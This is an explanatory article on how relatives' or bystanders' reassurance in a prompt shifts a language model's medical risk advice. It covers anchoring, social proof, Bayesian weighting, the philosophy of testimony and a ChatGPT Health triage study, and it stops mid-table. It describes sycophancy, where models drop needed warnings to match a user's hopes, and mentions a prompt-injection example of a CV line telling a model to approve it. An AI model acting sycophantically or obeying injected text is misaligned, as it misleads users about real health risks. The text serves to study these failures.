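# How other people's reassurance in a prompt changes a language model's judgment of risk

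## Opinions in prompts and how their effect is measured

People who ask a chatbot whether something is dangerous often mention what somebody else thinks of it, for example that a relative called it nothing, a doctor did not seem worried, or everybody at work does it. Such remarks can change the answer. Researchers in computer science, medicine and psychology study how large the change is and when it counts as a mistake. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The text the user submits is the *prompt*. The model's *risk assessment* is its judgment of how likely or serious a harm is, or how urgently to act on it.

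Take this request:

> I'm 46. My left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight two days ago. Should I get it looked at today, or can it wait until after the weekend?

Swelling in one calf after hours of sitting can come from a blood clot in a deep vein, which can break loose and lodge in the lungs. The sensible advice is to see a clinician the same day. Suppose a user describes this swelling to a model and adds, "My sister says it's nothing." The sister's view is a *third-party opinion*, meaning it belongs to someone other than the user or the model. It is also a *reassurance*, because it makes the danger seem small. The symptoms are the same, but the model may now answer that the visit can wait until Monday. Whether that is an error depends partly on the basis for the sister's opinion. She may be a nurse who has just examined the leg, or she may be two hundred miles away and want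 to stop talking about it.

### One text for facts, opinions and instructions

A language model receives a prompt as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with no separate fields for symptoms and comments. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. The post is about attacks, such as a job applicant hiding a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. But the sister's sentence and the mention of the swollen calf reach the model in the same way as that hidden line.

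Chat systems insert markers to show where the developer's instructions stop and the user's message starts. These markers are tokens too, and they differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents. Its experiments kept a passage identical to the byte and changed only the role label around it, and this affected how readily models flagged an error. Role labels show who is speaking, but they don't separate the symptom in the calf from the sister's opinion of it, because both are in the user's message. *ASIDE* (2025), an experimental design that builds the separation of instructions from data into the model itself, would also leave them together, because both are data. Its test places a stray instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, over 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. A model scores well if it carries out the stray instruction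 only when it is in the instruction part.

A model can use wording such as "my sister says" to recognize that an opinion follows, but the format of the input doesn't determine how much weight the model gives that opinion.

### Sorting the remarks

Remarks differ in their source, direction (reassuring or alarming) and form (a verdict, a figure or a description). The examples below are all reassuring.

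| Source | Verdict | Figure | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | "I think it's nothing." | "I'd put a clot at one in a hundred." | "It's a little puffy." |
| Acquaintance | "My sister says it's nothing." | "My sister puts a clot at one in a hundred." | "My sister says it hardly looks swollen." |
| Expert | "My doctor wasn't worried." | "My doctor said the risk was under 1 percent." | "My doctor called the swelling mild." |
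| Group | "Everyone tells me it's nothing." | "Nine people in ten on a forum said to wait." | "Everybody's legs puff up on planes." |

Each reassuring remark has an alarming counterpart ("My sister says it's a clot"), and a good experiment tests both. A model that judges the risk to be lower after reassurance and higher after alarm is following the remark. A model might instead become more cautious whenever a relative is mentioned, whatever the relative says, and a test with reassurance alone would not distinguish the two.

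Descriptions are harder to handle than verdicts because they offer a competing account of the facts, which a verdict leaves unchanged. *Minimization* makes the facts look less serious than a neutral account would, as when a calf is plainly swollen and the prompt calls it "a little puffy". *Exaggeration* makes them look more serious. But "hardly looks swollen" could also be an accurate observation by someone who has looked, in which case the model should adjust its judgment of the risk.

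### Anchoring, social proof and sycophancy

The sister's sentence might change the model's answer from "today" to "Monday" for several reasons. Psychology and computer science have names for these reasons, but writers often use them loosely.

*Anchoring* is the pull of an earlier figure or judgment on a later estimate. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration. Experimenters spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. None of this difference was justified, because the wheel held no information about the answer. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

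In the calf example, anchoring would occur if "one in a hundred" lowered the model's estimate to three in a hundred when it would otherwise have given fifteen. An irrelevant number, such as the user's seat number on the plane, should then also affect the estimate somewhat. It is less clear that "it's nothing" is an anchor. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that a suggested diagnosis is not an arbitrary starting point. It gives the clinician a hypothesis, and the clinician may then look for evidence that fits it, which is confirmation bias and calls for a different remedy. Figures from a colleague fall somewhere between an arbitrary number and a suggested diagnosis. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 medical providers and trainees scenarios that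 included a value from a prior assessment. Participants anchored on that value, with no significant difference by level of training. A prior assessment is normally informative, however, so some of its influence may have been reasonable.

A study of real emergency departments more closely resembles the case of the sister's remark, and it includes a check on whether the shift in judgment was justified. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, analysed 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients with congestive heart failure who arrived short of breath. Both heart failure and a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, can cause breathlessness. Before the physician sees the patient, a triage nurse records a reason for the visit. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1 percent of these visits, though all the patients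 had that diagnosis. After adjustment for clinical and demographic differences, physicians tested for embolism in 8.8 percent of the visits where the entry mentioned heart failure and in 13.4 percent of the others. When they did test, they took 15.5 minutes longer if the entry mentioned heart failure. They were also more likely to order a blood test for heart failure in those visits, at 78.0 percent compared with 71.1 percent in the others.

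Less testing would have been right if patients whose entry mentioned heart failure were at lower risk, but apparently they were not. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed an embolism in 1.2 percent of the patients with the mention and 1.1 percent of those without, although in the emergency department itself they had found one in only 0.08 percent and 0.23 percent. This is decent evidence that the reduction in testing was unjustified, but it has limits. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, which is wide relative to a rate of about 1 percent. Patients who blame their heart failure when they talk to the nurse may also tell the physician the same thing, so the written entry need not be the cause. It is also unclear whether "anchoring" is the right word. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed with two critics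 that earlier studies had used numerical anchors and that controlled experiments would help.

*Social proof* means treating what many people think or do as a reason to think or do it. "Everybody's legs puff up on planes" invites it, while one sister's opinion hardly does. The best-known experiments on conformity suggest that the number of people matters. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated one student among a group he had coached and asked them all to match the length of a line aloud. The coached students all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. People make mistakes on this task less than 1 percent of the time when alone, but the 123 students in the minority went along with the wrong answer in 36.8 percent of their choices. The error rate was 3.6 percent with one opponent, 13.6 percent with two and 31.8 percent with three, and then roughly levelled off. With one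 truthful partner, students made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group.

Asch's result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found an error rate of 33 percent in a Swiss replication, and 25 percent when they paid for correct answers. The result is also easy to overstate. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) notes that roughly 68 percent of the answers in Asch's critical rounds were independent, slightly more than his 1955 article implies.

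Some of Asch's students yielded because they decided that the rest of the group must be right, while others wanted to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. Social psychologists call the first informational influence and the second normative influence. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes normative influence as conforming to be liked and to avoid rejection. The sister is not in the conversation and cannot reject the model, but the user can, because developers train models partly on what users prefer.

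*Sycophancy* means moving towards the user's view further than the evidence in it justifies, though definitions vary. A popular one, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This works for trivia but less well for questions nobody can answer yet. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a "social" variety, in which the model affirms the user's actions or self-image without necessarily agreeing with any claim. An example would be "You know your own body, and it's wise not to overreact." The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did.

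*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter rule. An answer counts as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift damages the answer's grounding in evidence, for instance by dropping a needed warning. The rule has been tried on only 48 items so far, but it sorts the calf example sensibly. If the user thinks it is nothing, "That sounds fine, see how it is on Monday" is sycophantic, while "I hope you're right, but please get the leg looked at today" is not, because it is kind but keeps the warning.

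A model that defers to the sister is therefore not being sycophantic in the strict sense, unless it treats her remark as a hint of what the user hopes to hear. The two cases look identical in a single answer.

### Paired prompts

Researchers isolate the effect of a remark by using *paired prompts*, two prompts that are identical except for that remark. Sun and Kok (2024) used this method in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* to test models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They added a biasing sentence to the end of questions with two possible answers and found that the models' accuracy fell.

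Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "today" on one run and "Monday" on the next. The experimenter has to repeat each version or switch the randomness off, and should know how often the answer to the plain prompt changes between runs. Any extra sentence might also change the answer, which is a reason to include an unrelated control sentence such as "My sister is visiting this week."

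In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested prompts with no opinion, with the opinion of an unspecified third party, and with the same opinion from the user. The difference in results between the last two shows the added effect of the opinion coming from the user. This difference may understate sycophancy, because the researchers expect a third party's opinion, when it is the only one in the prompt, to suggest which way the user leans.

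A complete test varies the evidence too. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) writes the requirement in symbols. Let π(· | P, C, Q) be the model's distribution of answers to question Q, given context C and a remark P that exerts pressure, with ∅ for no remark. *Pressure independence* requires

π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q),

so that the remark changes nothing. *Evidence responsiveness* requires

π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q),

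where C′ is a context that supports the opposite answer. The calf example would need a partner in which, say, both ankles were slightly puffy and back to normal by morning. A model that ignored the whole message would satisfy the equality perfectly, hence the second condition. Both are crude, though. Any difference at all satisfies the inequality, however tiny, and the equality is only fair if the remark holds no evidence. Apply it to a nurse who has examined the leg and it penalises a model for listening.

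### From counts to odds ratios

Researchers can measure the remark's effect across the pairs in several ways. The *shift rate* is the share of pairs in which the answer moves in the direction of the remark, even by one step, such as from "go now" to "go today". The *flip rate* is the share in which the decision itself changes, from "today" to "it can wait" or the reverse. Neither rate counts a case in which the model lowers its estimate of a clot from 40 percent to 20 percent but still advises a visit today. To capture such changes, researchers ask for a percentage and record the *change in stated probability*. Atwell and colleagues also asked indirectly, by having the model say how often it would call the statement true if asked ten times. They treat such numbers as observable behaviour and make no claim about the model's internal workings.

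None of these measures separates justified from unjustified changes in a model's answers. Atwell and colleagues point out that a switch may be a rational response to new evidence, and that measuring accuracy requires a known right answer. Accuracy can also hide changes, because it stays the same if ten answers go from right to wrong and ten go from wrong to right. Bayes' rule determines how far an answer should move in response to new evidence.

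Medical studies often report an *odds ratio*. In an invented example, a researcher writes 200 requests like the one about the calf, all of which call for same-day care, and gives each to a model with and without the sister's remark.

| Prompt | "It can wait" | "Get seen today" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the remark | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Facts alone | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The probability of "it can wait" is 60/200, or 30 percent, with the remark and 30/200, or 15 percent, without it. The *risk ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, or 2.0, so the bad advice is twice as common with the remark. Odds are the number of cases where something happens divided by the number where it does not, so the odds here are 60/140 = 0.429 with the remark and 30/170 = 0.176 without it. The odds ratio is 0.429/0.176, or about 2.43.

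The two ratios differ because of what each divides by. A probability has all 200 answers underneath it. The odds have only the remaining answers, and as "it can wait" becomes more common, fewer of those remain. With p₁ for the probability with the remark and p₀ for the probability without,

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁).

When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. If it occurs in 6 of 200 answers in one group and 3 of 200 in the other, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.03. In the emergency departments that Ly and colleagues studied, testing was fairly uncommon, and the adjusted rates of 8.8 and 13.4 percent give a risk ratio of 0.66 and an odds ratio of 0.62. When the counts are 160 and 80 out of 200, the risk ratio is still 2, but the odds ratio is 6. Reading an odds ratio of 6 as "six times as likely" can therefore be badly wrong. This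 matters for the test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which reports the effect of relatives' reassurance as an odds ratio.

Statisticians like odds ratios partly because they show the same strength of effect whichever outcome one counts. If we count "get seen today" in the table instead, the odds ratio changes from 2.43 to its reciprocal, 0.41. The risk ratio changes from 2.0 to 0.82, which makes the same effect look much smaller.

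The table also leaves out the pairing between each request's answers with and without the remark. Suppose that 35 of the 200 requests flipped from "today" to "it can wait" when the remark was added, and 5 flipped the other way. The totals would be the same as above, with a net change of 15 percentage points, but the flip rate would be 40 out of 200, or 20 percent. An odds ratio for matched pairs uses only the requests that flipped, so it would be 35/5, or 7. This ratio measures how lopsided the flips were, while the 2.43 measures how far apart the totals were.

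## How much a bystander's word should count

The sister's "it's nothing" is evidence of safety only if people say such things more often when nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising an estimate when evidence arrives, turns that difference into a number. It is easiest to use in odds:

odds of an emergency after the remark = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of hearing the remark when the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it when the danger is not real. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the danger is real, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

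Suppose that 20 percent of people who describe calf symptoms like those in the example have an emergency, and that a friend says "it's nothing" in 80 percent of emergencies and 90 percent of harmless cases. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. The odds of an emergency are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 before the remark and 0.25 × 0.89 = 0.222 after it, which is a probability of 0.222/1.222, or 18.2 percent. The remark lowers the probability by less than two percentage points because the friend says it almost as often in emergencies as in harmless cases.

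The same friend's alarm should raise the estimate by more than the reassurance lowers it. Suppose the friend says "that looks bad" on the remaining occasions, which are 20 percent of the emergencies and 10 percent of the harmless cases. The ratio is then 2, and the chance of an emergency rises from 20 to 33.3 percent. Over all cases, the friend reassures 88 percent of the time and raises the alarm 12 percent of the time, so the many small drops and few large rises average out to the original 20 percent. This holds for any speaker, because an estimate that could be expected to fall on average should have been lower from the start. A model that shifts its estimate equally far for reassurance and alarm is therefore not necessarily fair, and with this friend it would be wrong about at least one of them. *BASIL*, a study by Atwell and colleagues, uses Bayes' rule in this way to test models for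 sycophancy.

### Five friends and one story

If five friends say "it's nothing" and each has judged the leg independently, their ratios multiply. Five factors of 0.89 make 0.55, which lowers the chance of an emergency to 12.2 percent. "Independently" means that once we know whether the leg is an emergency, learning one friend's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Friends' verdicts are rarely independent in this sense. If one friend looked at the leg and the other four are repeating her account, they would agree with her whether or not it was an emergency. Each of the four then has a ratio of 1, and the chance stays at 18.2 percent.

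Usually nobody knows whether the other four judged for themselves or only repeated her. If the two are equally likely, the probability of hearing five reassurances is the average of 0.80 and 0.80⁵ in an emergency, which is 0.564, and the average of 0.90 and 0.90⁵ in a harmless case, which is 0.745. The ratio is 0.76, which puts the chance of an emergency at 15.9 percent. That is closer to the figure for one friend than to the figure for five, because copying makes unanimity more likely.

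The user also chooses whom to mention. If five of seven independent friends were reassuring and two were alarmed, their opinions together would raise the chance to 35.7 percent, but a prompt that quoted only the five reassuring ones would make it look like 12.2 percent.

### When a lower chance should change the advice

A chatbot that answers the calf question has to say "today" or "Monday", so the probability matters only through a decision. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to connect the two. Let the *cost* be what a same-day visit takes from someone who turns out not to need it, in time, money, worry and needless tests. Let the *benefit* be what someone with a real emergency gains by going today. At a probability p, going today is worth p × benefit and costs (1 − p) × cost. The two are equal when

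p = cost / (cost + benefit),

and above that threshold the right advice is to go. A threshold of 15 percent corresponds to a cost of 3 and a benefit of 17, so that a needed visit does nearly six times as much good as an unneeded one does harm.

With a starting chance of 20 percent and this threshold, the invented friends come out as follows.

| Reassurance | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards | Advice |
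|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20.0% | Today |
| One friend | 0.89 | 18.2% | Today |
| Two independent friends | 0.79 | 16.5% | Today |
| Three independent friends | 0.70 | 14.9% | Can wait |
| Five independent friends | 0.55 | 12.2% | Can wait |
| Five friends, one account | 0.89 | 18.2% | Today |
| Five friends, even chance of one account | 0.76 | 15.9% | Today |

A model is right to lower its estimate from 20 to 18 percent because of one friend's reassurance, but it should not switch its advice to "Monday", because 18 percent is still above the 15 percent threshold. If the facts alone had put the chance at 16 percent, the same reassurance would have lowered it to 14.5 percent, and the switch would have been right. A weak remark can therefore justify changing the advice when the estimate starts just above the threshold, but a higher estimate requires a stronger remark. The likelihood ratio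 required is the threshold odds divided by the starting odds, which is 0.71 from 20 percent and 0.26 from 40 percent.

These conclusions depend on the threshold, and 15 percent may be too high for dangerous conditions. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an unneeded intervention counts as 5 units of harm, an undetected disease as 95 and a detected one as 15. The benefit of intervening is then 80, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6 percent. At that threshold, none of the reassurances in the table would change the advice; changing it would take twelve independent friends. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating without one. Telling someone to have a leg examined is closer to ordering a test, and that threshold should be low because an examination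 is a small burden compared with a missed clot.

Some remarks affect the burden of seeking care instead of the probability of harm. "My sister would have to drive me three hours" is not evidence about clots, but if the drive doubles the burden from 3 to 6, the threshold for seeking care rises to 26 percent and waiting becomes defensible on the facts alone.

### What a parent's worry is worth

Medical researchers have measured likelihood ratios for one kind of bystander, the parent of a sick child. Van den Bruel, Haj-Hassan and colleagues (2010) reviewed 30 studies of the signs of serious infection in children outside hospital wards. They treated a sign as a red flag if its ratio when present was above 5, and treated its absence as grounds for ruling out infection if its ratio when absent was below 0.2. Parental concern had a ratio of 14.4 when present (confidence interval 9.3 to 22.1), which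 put it among the strongest red flags.

The figure comes from a single Belgian study, described in *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* (Harley, Latour and Schlapbach, 2019). Of 3,981 children with an acute illness, 31 had a serious infection. Parents counted as concerned if they said this illness was different from earlier ones, which they did for 46.4 percent of the seriously infected children and 3.2 percent of the others. When parents did not say this, the likelihood ratio was 0.55, which happens to equal the combined ratio for the five independent friends. Parental concern therefore raised the chance of serious infection from 0.8 percent to roughly 10 percent, while its absence lowered the chance only to 0.4 percent.

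So a parent's worry was much stronger evidence than a lack of worry. *Klinische signalen van ernstige infecties bij kinderen* (2011), a shortened Dutch version of the review, concludes that a doctor who waits for parents to voice concern will miss seriously ill children, since the parents of half of them had voiced none. A lack of concern is more useful when combined with a fact. If the child was not short of breath and the parents were not worried, the ratio for pneumonia was 0.07.

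Later studies in emergency departments found a very different value for parents' alarm. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, asked nearly the same question about 162 feverish children in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, gave a questionnaire to the parents of 2,375 children in northern Finland before a physician had assessed the child. Of these children, 23.9 percent were severely ill. The Finnish ratios below are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

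| Study | What the parent reported | Ratio if reported | Ratio if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian study in Van den Bruel and colleagues | Illness different from earlier ones | 14.4 | 0.55 |
| Urbane and colleagues | Illness different or more severe | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Pöyry and colleagues | Moderate or high worry | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| Pöyry and colleagues | Child particularly ill or something seriously wrong | 1.8 | 0.70 |

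The last column hardly changes from study to study, while the value of alarm falls from 14 to almost nothing. In Finland, more than four-fifths of the parents of mildly ill children were worried too, which is presumably why they had come, so a parent's worry gave the doctor little information and only the rare lack of worry was informative. The setting may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differ in their wording, in the illnesses they counted and in how many children were seriously ill. The Riga parents also mostly answered after a doctor had examined the child, when they might already have picked up the doctor's view.

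Parents can still notice things that others miss. *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern* (Sever, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2023) covers 492 children whom Australian hospitals were already evaluating for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors' concern weakly predicted sepsis and parents' concern did not, but parents' concern, unlike that of nurses and doctors, was associated with bacterial infection. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes another Australian programme, in which staff asked caregivers at every check of vital signs whether they were worried that the child was getting worse. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers were yes. Of the children with a worried caregiver, 6.9 percent went to intensive care, compared with 1.8 percent of the rest, and in about 19 percent of cases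 the worry came before any abnormal vital sign.

The ratios of 14.4 and 1.1 should not be applied to a sister's opinion of a calf, because the parents were with the child and most of them knew how that child behaves when well. Also, a parent who isn't worried hasn't necessarily told anyone "it's nothing". But in both cases, how informative a remark is depends on how freely people make it, and the ratio for reassurance can't be inferred from the ratio for alarm.

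In the Belgian data, the doctor's feeling that something was wrong had a likelihood ratio of 23.5, and the parents' concern had one of 14.4. According to a second analysis that Harley and colleagues describe, parental concern was the strongest influence on whether the doctor had that feeling. Multiplying the two ratios would give 338, which is close to proof, but it would count some of the parents' concern twice. A prompt that says "I'm worried, and the doctor is too" may therefore contain less evidence than two independent opinions.

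### Facts and verdicts

When a bystander says "She was confused this morning," she reports an observation whose medical meaning the model can judge for itself. Even if she is a somewhat unreliable witness, her report of an important fact like this can outweigh many verdicts like "she's fine." Suppose, again with invented numbers, that confusion occurs in 30 percent of emergencies and 3 percent of harmless cases, a ratio of 10. Suppose also that the bystander reports confusion 90 percent of the time when it happened and 2 percent of the time when it did not. The ratio for her report is then 0.284/0.046, or about 6, which raises a 20 percent chance of an emergency to about 60 percent.

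When a bystander gives only a verdict, such as "it's nothing," its weight should depend on what she based it on. The relevant ratio compares how often she would say this in emergencies and in harmless cases, where both kinds of case share all the facts already in the prompt. If the sister knows only what the user has typed, her verdict adds only her skill at reading those facts, which is little for a layperson. If she has pressed the calf and looked at the other leg, her verdict also reflects observations that the prompt leaves out. Often the best response is to ask what she saw.

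A bystander's verdict is sometimes more useful than the individual facts they report. In the study by Pöyry and colleagues, many single observations did little to separate severe cases from mild ones. For example, parents reported that the child was paying them less attention than usual in 17.8 percent of the severe cases and 10.9 percent of the mild ones, a ratio of only 1.6. When the researchers trained a program on all the answers, the most useful answer for predicting admission to hospital was the parents' opinion on whether the child needed treatment. For intensive care, it was the answer about the child's skin and general appearance. A parent's overall judgment can draw on signs that no questionnaire lists. Such judgments can also be close to a professional's. *Caregiver alignment with triage acuity levels* reports that caregivers of 2,126 children in Swiss emergency departments agreed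 with the triage nurse on urgency in 89 percent of cases.

### Does a friend's word need support?

The calculation starts from a ratio, and we have no recorded ratio for a stranger's sister. Philosophers have long argued about what to do in such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the two main camps.

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that we may believe what someone tells us only if we have positive reasons to think them reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. Hume called reasoning from other people's reports "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life", as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, but he thought experience had to justify it. The best argument for reductionism is that anything weaker permits gullibility. If we didn't need positive reasons, a reader could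 justifiably believe an anonymous blogger's claim just because they had no reason to doubt it.

Their opponents, who follow Thomas Reid and more recently C. A. J. Coady, hold that we may believe what people tell us unless something counts against it. Reid compared testimony to perception. He thought people trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and are just as naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe others and to sense when a speaker shouldn't be trusted. Coady argued that the Humean demand is impossible to meet, because we rely on a second person to check what the first says about medicine or history, and on a third to check the second. Small children could never meet the demand, yet they plainly learn from their parents.

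Some Humeans reply that we need only check the particular speaker on the particular subject. This is an improvement, and it fits the case of the swollen calf. Elizabeth Fricker has argued that testimony is too varied to be reliable or unreliable as a whole, since people are good witnesses to some things and bad witnesses to others. A chatbot has to take the user's word about the swelling and the flight, or it could not answer at all. But it can still doubt the sister's verdict, because most people can tell whether a leg is swollen but few can tell whether a clot is the cause.

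The two camps therefore disagree less about the friend than they seem to. A Humean gives "it's nothing" no weight until there is some sign that the friend can recognise a clot. A follower of Reid starts by believing it, but the swelling after a long flight and friends' tendency to be comforting already count against it. Both end up giving the remark a ratio close to 1. They disagree about a friend who reports a fact that nothing contradicts, such as the confusion this morning. Reid's side has the better argument there, at least when ignoring a true report could be fatal and checking a false one would take an afternoon.

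Humeans want independent support for testimony, and a physician's training, licence and record of results provide it. Coady would reply that the patient knows of these mostly by hearsay. A language model relies on hearsay even more, since its training text consists largely of what people have said. It also has only the user's word that the physician was not worried. The default standing of testimony gives the model fairly good reason to believe the user's report of that conversation, but it does not guarantee that the physician examined this leg or that "not worried" meant more than politeness.

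### Does a physician's word replace other reasons?

Suppose the doctor did examine the leg and called it harmless. One tradition holds that the patient should then stop weighing their own reasons. Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. On their view, an authority's word is a *preemptive* reason, which replaces the reasons a person already had instead of adding to them. The person still has those earlier reasons but should no longer count them when deciding what to do or believe.

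Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's main argument, which is about track records. In cases where I am wrong more often than the authority, I could form my own view first and then give the authority's view some extra weight. But I would still sometimes overrule it, and when I did, I would make mistakes at my own higher rate. I can match the authority's record only by always following it. Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If green comes up 75 percent of the time, rats learn to always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green on about 75 percent of trials and are right only 62.5 percent of the time.

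Two of Lackey's objections to preemption seem decisive. The first is that preemption can't explain how a patient recognizes outrageous advice. Zagzebski answers that a patient prescribed 4,000 pills an hour would stop regarding the physician as an authority. But the patient can only see that the advice is outrageous by weighing it against everything else they know about pills, which preemption rules out. The second is that a patient can follow the expert every time and still keep all their own reasons, as long as they give the expert's word more weight than all of them.

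Suppose a doctor judges correctly nine times in ten and a patient seven times in ten, their errors are independent, and the odds of an emergency start out even. The doctor says the patient's leg is harmless, and the patient thinks it is an emergency. Under both preemption and weighing, the doctor is probably right, as Lackey says. But preemption leaves a 10 percent chance of an emergency, and weighing leaves 21 percent. If the threshold for seeking care today is 15 percent, a patient who defers to the doctor will wait, and one who weighs both opinions will go. Raz's argument treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is not true in medicine.

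Preemption is still right in one common situation, when the doctor knows everything the patient knows and uses it better. The patient's own reading of the symptoms then adds nothing, and including it would count the same evidence twice. Hexsel defends a narrower version of the thesis, on which laypeople may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. That range ought to include cases where new facts have emerged. The Riga study gives an idea of how much an examining doctor's reassurance can lower the chance of serious illness. Urbane and colleagues report that, before any test results were in, clinicians felt sure the illness would pass by itself in 2 of the 46 children with a serious bacterial infection and 44 of the 115 others. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which would lower a 20 percent chance to 2.8 percent. The estimate depends on only two infected children,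 but even the weak end of its confidence interval would leave the chance at 10 percent, under the threshold. If the patient becomes confused the next day, the invented ratio of 10 for confusion raises the chance from 2.8 to 22 percent, and the earlier reassurance is no longer enough to settle the question.

Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisers, the way a jury treats expert witnesses, and expect them to give reasons and answer questions. One of her examples is an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so. The oncologist may well know this is true, but she can't explain the diagnosis or respond to a challenge, and Lackey thinks she should not flatly assert it as an expert. A user who types "my doctor wasn't worried" is in a similar position. The model can't question the doctor, but it can ask the user when the doctor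 examined them and what has changed since.

A friend who judges clots no better than the model does fails Raz's test, so the friend's word does not preempt the model's own judgment and is weighed with the other evidence, where it counts for little. The test compares the adviser with whoever receives the advice, which is why some experiments tell a model how accurate its adviser has been. A nurse who has felt the patient's calf may know more about it than any model reading a description, though the same may not be true of a cardiologist who has only heard about it.

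## The ChatGPT Health test with relatives who played symptoms down

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team led by the physician Ashwin Ramaswamy began sending it invented cases. Half of the messages included a remark from family or friends who played down the symptoms. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the remark shifted the tool's advice in borderline cases, with an odds ratio of 11.7. The study's tables support a much smaller effect than the twelvefold one described in some press accounts, and they don't establish whether the remark made the advice less urgent on balance.

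### How the test worked

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory values, for a total of 60 vignettes, or short written cases. ChatGPT Health had to *triage* each one, which means deciding how soon the patient needs care and from whom. It answered with a letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency room now.

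Three physicians independently used published guidelines to choose the right level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. Only one level was acceptable for 30 of the vignettes, the *clear cases*, while either of two adjacent levels was acceptable for the other 30, the *edge cases*. For example, the physicians accepted both C and D for a swollen calf after a long journey. They accepted the same pair in 24 of the 30 edge cases, so in most of them the open question is whether the patient should go to the emergency room now or see a doctor within two days.

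The team tested each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants. These covered every combination of whether the patient was Black or White, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it contained the remark. The team sent each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation. The messages form paired prompts that are identical except that one contains the remark and the other does not.

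The message opened with a request for help and an instruction to base the answer only on the information in the message. The patient's age and gender came next, then the remark, then the symptoms, the history and any measurements. The message ended with instructions to give one letter, a confidence percentage and an explanation of at most 150 words. The instructions required a letter even if the tool would normally ask clarifying questions, so it could not ask what the relative had seen.

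The templates in the supplement have only a placeholder for the remark, and the exact wording is in the released prompts. The abstract describes the remarks as family or friends minimizing the symptoms, and the paper's table of conditions records the remark only as present or absent. One peer reviewer summarized the manipulation as "false reassurance/alarm", which would mean that some of the relatives sounded worried, but the paper mentions only minimizing. The difference matters because many of the shifts were towards more urgent care.

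### What 11.7 measures

The team tested eight hypotheses fixed in advance, and only the one about the remark in edge cases gave a significant result. Three of the eight are shown here.

| Cases and outcome | Sentence tested | Without it | With it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases, any shift | Remark | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) | 11.7 (3.7 to 36.6) |
| Edge cases, any shift | Obstacle to care | 17 of 240 (7.1%) | 23 of 240 (9.6%) | 1.6 (0.7 to 3.6) |
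| Clear urgent cases, under-triage | Remark | 20 of 112 (17.9%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) | 0.31 (0.07 to 1.30) |

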